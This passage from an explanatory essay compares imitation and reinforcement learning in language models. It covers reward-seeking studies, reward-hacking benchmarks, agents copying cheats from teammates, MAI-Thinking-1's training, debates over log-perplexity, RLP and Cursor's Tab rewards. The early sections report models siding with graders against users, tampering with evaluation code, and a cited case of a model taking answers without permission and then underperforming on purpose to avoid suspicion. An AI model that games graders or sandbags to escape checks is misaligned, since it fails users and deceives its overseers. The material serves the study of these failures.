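| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

What the model believed the grader rewards changed how often it broke the promise by 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint and by 78 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any of these documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

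Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other, leaving out the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend held on average, but the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. All the evidence comes from a single training run, without the safety training that developers normally add.

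Still, there is a good reason to expect the trend elsewhere. A habit that suits one training task earns reward only on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) turns this into a mathematical framework, which predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

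### How well the remedies work

Better checks can reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. Simple measures to close off the shortcuts lowered the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

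A check also has to cover more than the tests. The US standards agency NIST points out that one popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent may be able to look up the newer code. Stricter checking can also teach a model to hide what it does. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

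Better checks do less to prevent reward-seeking. When the grader is accurate, a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend, so training has nothing to correct. The model can misbehave later, when it believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader rewards something else.

More varied environments would have helped KataGo, but the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues suggests that more variety could make reward-seeking more common. The effect probably depends largely on the graders. Doing what the user asked also works across environments, as long as the graders reward it. If one environment in ten rewards a cheat instead, a model that does whatever the grader rewards will score higher overall than one that does what the user asked. Adding many environments with careless graders might therefore be worse than adding none.

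A third remedy is to keep the model close to an imitator, with the kind of penalty that AlphaStar and the Minecraft player needed for other reasons. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

An honest solution and a successful cheat earn the same reward, so training with the penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose the imitator solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and cheats successfully once in 10,000 attempts. After training, honest solutions still outnumber cheats by 3,000 to one. On a harder problem, the imitator might find an honest solution once in 100,000 attempts and a cheat once in 1,000. Cheats then make up 99% of the successes. The penalty therefore protects best on problems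 the imitator already solves honestly, where protection is least needed. This could be one reason why Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks.

The remedy also assumes that the imitator starts out honest, but people cut corners too, and an imitator learns from their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When an agent saw a cheat that had counted as a success, it cheated in 94% of cases. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The experiments show how easily a bad method can spread by example, but they don't directly test imitation learning, because the agents were copying what they read during the task and their developers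 had probably trained them by reward as well.

Højmark and colleagues provide a more direct test. To check their method, they trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, to please its grader, using only fine-tuning on example transcripts and no further reward training. When they swapped which coding style the grader and the users supposedly preferred, the model's use of one style shifted by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of a reward-seeking one therefore risks copying its tendency to please the grader along with its skills.

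## What each kind of training contributes to current models

Commercial language models learn both by imitation and from consequences, but few developers publish how much of each they use. Microsoft's 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it built without distillation from other developers' models, is detailed enough to follow the model's training.

### One model from start to finish

MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters but uses only about 35 billion for each token. Every second layer contains 512 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a network store more without doing more computation per token.

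Microsoft AI trained the model in three main stages:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Feedback | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text and code by people | The actual next token | 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 processors |
| Midtraining | A better selection of the same material, in longer documents | The actual next token | 3.55 trillion tokens, mostly on 8,192 processors |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at tasks | Automatic checks, human preferences and safety signals | Up to 4,864 processors in one job |

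Code made up 54.6% of the pretraining tokens, science and mathematics 21.2%, and general web text 14.9%. The team used about half of its 8.1 trillion tokens of web text, but trained on its 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics more than five times. Sutton's warning that human text is running short therefore applies here to high-quality mathematics but not to web text.

A common rule of thumb for the computation in training is six operations per active parameter per token. For pretraining, that gives

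$$6\times(35\times10^{9})\times(30\times10^{12})\approx 6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations. By the same rule, midtraining added about 12%.

The network only imitates during these two stages, but the engineers chose what it imitates by trial and error. They trained several thousand small models on different mixtures of data and compared how well each predicted text kept out of training. Results from small models can be misleading, as the team had learned from an earlier generation. Small models trained on a science-heavy mixture predicted scientific text better than those trained on a code-heavy one. But when the team trained a larger model, with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens of each mixture, the code-heavy model overtook the other midway through training, even on scientific text. The team suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which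 made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one.

Microsoft AI also set up pretraining with the later stages in mind. Developers usually shrink the size of each update to about a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining, but Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth because its models did better after reinforcement learning that way.

At the end of midtraining, the model could predict many kinds of text, but it had not yet been taught how to behave, work through a long task or judge how long to think. The team used reinforcement learning to train three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The largest of these jobs used 4,096 processors to generate attempts and 768 to update the model. This means 84% of the hardware went into producing training data, which already exist in pretraining.

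The team then distilled the specialists into one student model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft AI also lists supervised fine-tuning on answers written by models. Even a company that refuses to copy its competitors' models therefore uses imitation in later training, with its own models as the demonstrators.

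DeepSeek reported that pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, took about 2.66 million processor-hours. All the later training for R1 and R1-Zero took about 147,000 processor-hours, or 5.5% as much. For V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining.

The amount of computation a training stage uses is a poor guide to what it contributes. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much computation as pretraining, but it multiplied the model's score on the AIME math exam by five. The base model already solved some of the problems before reinforcement learning.

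### How much better prediction has become

Developers can measure the contribution of pretraining more directly, by testing how well a model predicts text before any later training. They rarely publish the results, but in November 2026 OpenAI published them for its models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

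overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge between about 0.70 and 0.68.

These differences are averages per token, so even small ones add up over a passage. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or 40%. At 0.76, the typical probability is 47%. Over 100 tokens, the difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the better model assigns the whole passage a probability $e^{15}$, or about three million, times higher.

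METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

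The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an unexciting explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then put two years of research into a finished model all at once, in about March 2026. After that, it could progress quickly by using previously unusable computing power. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation has to be better. If gw is right, part of the recent speed of progress comes from catching up and won't last.

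Next-token prediction was still improving in 2026. OpenAI's chart plots the models by date, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against computation.

The measurements also have some weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it acknowledges is small. Critics have pointed out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Microsoft AI's tests make this less of a worry, because six base models from four developers ranked in the same order on unseen code, questions and answers, science, and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was best on all four, and Microsoft's own base model was second.

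A change in how models divide text into tokens could also distort the record. If a new model's tokens are 5% longer on average, the same text contains about 5% fewer of them. A model that predicts the text equally well then has a loss per token about 5% higher, such as 0.96 instead of 0.91. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the figures understate progress in those years. Microsoft AI avoided the problem by measuring loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokens.

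### Progress while the loss stood still

The same record can support the opposite of Pachocki's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

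Other measurements fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of ability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

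Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the case with specific models in December 2026. Pachocki had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to log-perplexity and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), replied that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal, in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), reports the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale:

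| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in log-perplexity. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than the others but lacked the reasoning training of o1 and o3, and it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. The pattern is the same on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

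In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica rightly credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain. Part of the gain also depends on computation, because o3 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and so uses far more computation on each question than GPT-4o does. o3 learned from reward to use that computation well, but a developer who turned off the extra reasoning would lose part of the gain without changing the training.

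Pachocki and Kaplan are also answering different questions. Kaplan shows that later training can add a lot to a base model that is already good. Pachocki claims that later training depends on what the base model has learned, which Kaplan's figures don't contradict. A contradiction would be a base model as weak as GPT-3.5's reaching the level of o3 through reward training. Nobody appears to have published such a test at this scale, but the available evidence favours Pachocki. DeepSeek's engineers found that small base models improved little on AIME problems when trained by reward, and the Minecraft player that started from random weights never reliably collected a log.

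OpenAI's best mathematical results in 2026 came after log-perplexity had fallen to about 0.76, which suggests that better prediction mattered. But a model that writes research proofs has also had later training, and OpenAI's figures don't show what its base model could have done without it.

Mowshowitz's conclusion may be slightly too strong not only because of the change of tokens but also because a developer can use progress in pretraining to reach the same loss at lower cost. GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than GPT-4, so OpenAI may have got better at pretraining in those years without lowering its models' log-perplexity. Cheaper models also help reinforcement learning directly, because the model has to generate many attempts.

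### Dividing the credit

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a statistical estimate. In November 2026 Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models with known base models and known scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text newer than any of their training data, then fitted the formula

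$$\text{score}=a+b\times\text{log-perplexity}+c\times\text{release date}$$

The number $c$ is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict equally well. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3}\approx 52\%$$

with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web text instead of code. If it held for the leading companies too, a limit on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

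The 52% includes everything that can improve a finished model without improving its base model's predictions, such as reward, supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a stronger teacher and longer reasoning at the time of answering. A small model that copies DeepSeek-R1's solutions improves by imitation alone, yet its gain counts towards the 52%, so the 52% and 48% can't be read as the separate contributions of reward and imitation.

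Some pretraining may count towards it too. If a developer adds a large collection of worked science problems during midtraining, the model may do much better on science exams but predict news articles and computer code no better than before. Ivanov's formula would attribute the improvement to the later date, not the pretraining.

The other 48%, or 6.4 points a year, is what remains after subtracting 6.9 from 13.3, but those two figures describe different groups of models. The 6.9 points come from all 19 models, including small ones, while the 13.3 points come from whichever models led the field at the time. Small models may have improved at a different rate. The split also depends on the estimate of frontier progress. Epoch AI's own estimate is 16.6 points a year, and dividing 6.9 by that would give 42% instead of 52%.

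Even with perfect data, the credit given to each kind of training would depend on which we count first. Suppose a weak base model scores 20 and a strong one scores 30, and reward training raises them to 40 and 70. Going from the weak base model to the strong one with reward training adds 50 points. If we count the better base model first, it gets credit for 10 points and reward training for 40, but if we count reward training first, it gets 20 and the better base model gets 30. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each kind of training makes the other more valuable.

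Ivanov's formula has no term for such an effect. It still fits the scores well ($R^2=0.90$), so the effect may be modest across these models, but 19 models are too few to rule it out. The sample also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the computer. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, particularly if a limit on log-perplexity gave those companies a reason to put all their effort into later training.

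### Where the stages overlap

The results of earlier attempts already shape the text that models learn to predict in pretraining. All these comparisons, however, treat pretraining as imitation of people and later training as learning from consequences.

Learning from consequences contributes to pretraining partly through the selection of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of network designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of a 2025 collection trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model and used it to choose the text, so their selection depended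 on how text affected the models that learned from it.

Patel and Han's largest runs used about $10^{19}$ operations, roughly 600,000 times fewer than MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining. They expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have room for both useful and useless text. But Microsoft AI also filtered its text heavily. Language models rated some pages for quality and selected which passages to keep, though they could only delete text. For midtraining, the team kept documents that showed technical correctness and at least some depth of reasoning. These filters rely on a model's assessment of a text, so they are a weaker check than running a program or repeating an experiment.

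Other developers use models to write part of the pretraining text. Qwen3's pretraining data contained 36 trillion tokens, and earlier Qwen models, including specialists in mathematics and code, produced trillions of them. When a model that has learned from reward writes a textbook chapter or a worked solution, later models can acquire some of what it learned from reward by predicting the next token of that text. Their log-perplexity and benchmark scores may then improve together, and no measurement on the finished base model can separate what it learned from human text and what it learned from another model's practice. Patel and Han say that AI companies use such synthetic data widely, but did not test how well it works.

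Reward can also enter pretraining directly. In 2025 researchers at NVIDIA introduced a method called RLP, which applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text. Before predicting a token $x$, the model writes a short thought. Its reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

$$r=\log p(x\mid\text{text so far, thought})-\log p_0(x\mid\text{text so far})$$

Here $p_0$ is the prediction of a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that doesn't write a thought. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.6, the reward is $\log 3\approx 1.1$. If the thought lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The method needs no test suite or answer key, because the next token in the document serves as the answer.

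The researchers applied RLP to base models after ordinary pretraining. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it raised the average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%, and the advantage remained after later training. This is in slight tension with Pachocki's observation that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower log-perplexity. The two results may be compatible, since RLP trains the model to write thoughts that help it predict the next token, whereas reasoning models usually learn to write thoughts that lead to a correct final answer.

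RLP combines the two kinds of training. As in reinforcement learning, the model tries a thought of its own and is changed by the result, but the thought is rewarded for bringing the model's prediction closer to what somebody wrote. If the text contains a common mistake, a thought that leads the model to predict that mistake earns a reward. RLP can teach a model to think before it predicts, but it adds no facts from outside the text.

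### Learning from users

Some products keep learning after release. The coding tool Cursor, for example, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, the company described how it trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. The model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion.

The numbers determine when the model should speak up. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

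$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Nobody has to label the right moment to interrupt. The company reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before.

The training is on-policy, so the company has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next update. In 2025, one round of release and data collection took about two hours. Patel complained that most of a model's computation goes to serving users and that the model learns nothing from it. Tab shows that a company can turn some of that use into training, at least where people respond within seconds, millions of times a day.

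This still falls short of the continual learning that Sutton and Javed have in mind, because each update pools the responses of many users. The reward also comes from the programmer's judgement when reading the code, so the model gets 0.75 for a plausible line that the programmer accepts, even if that line breaks a test an hour later.
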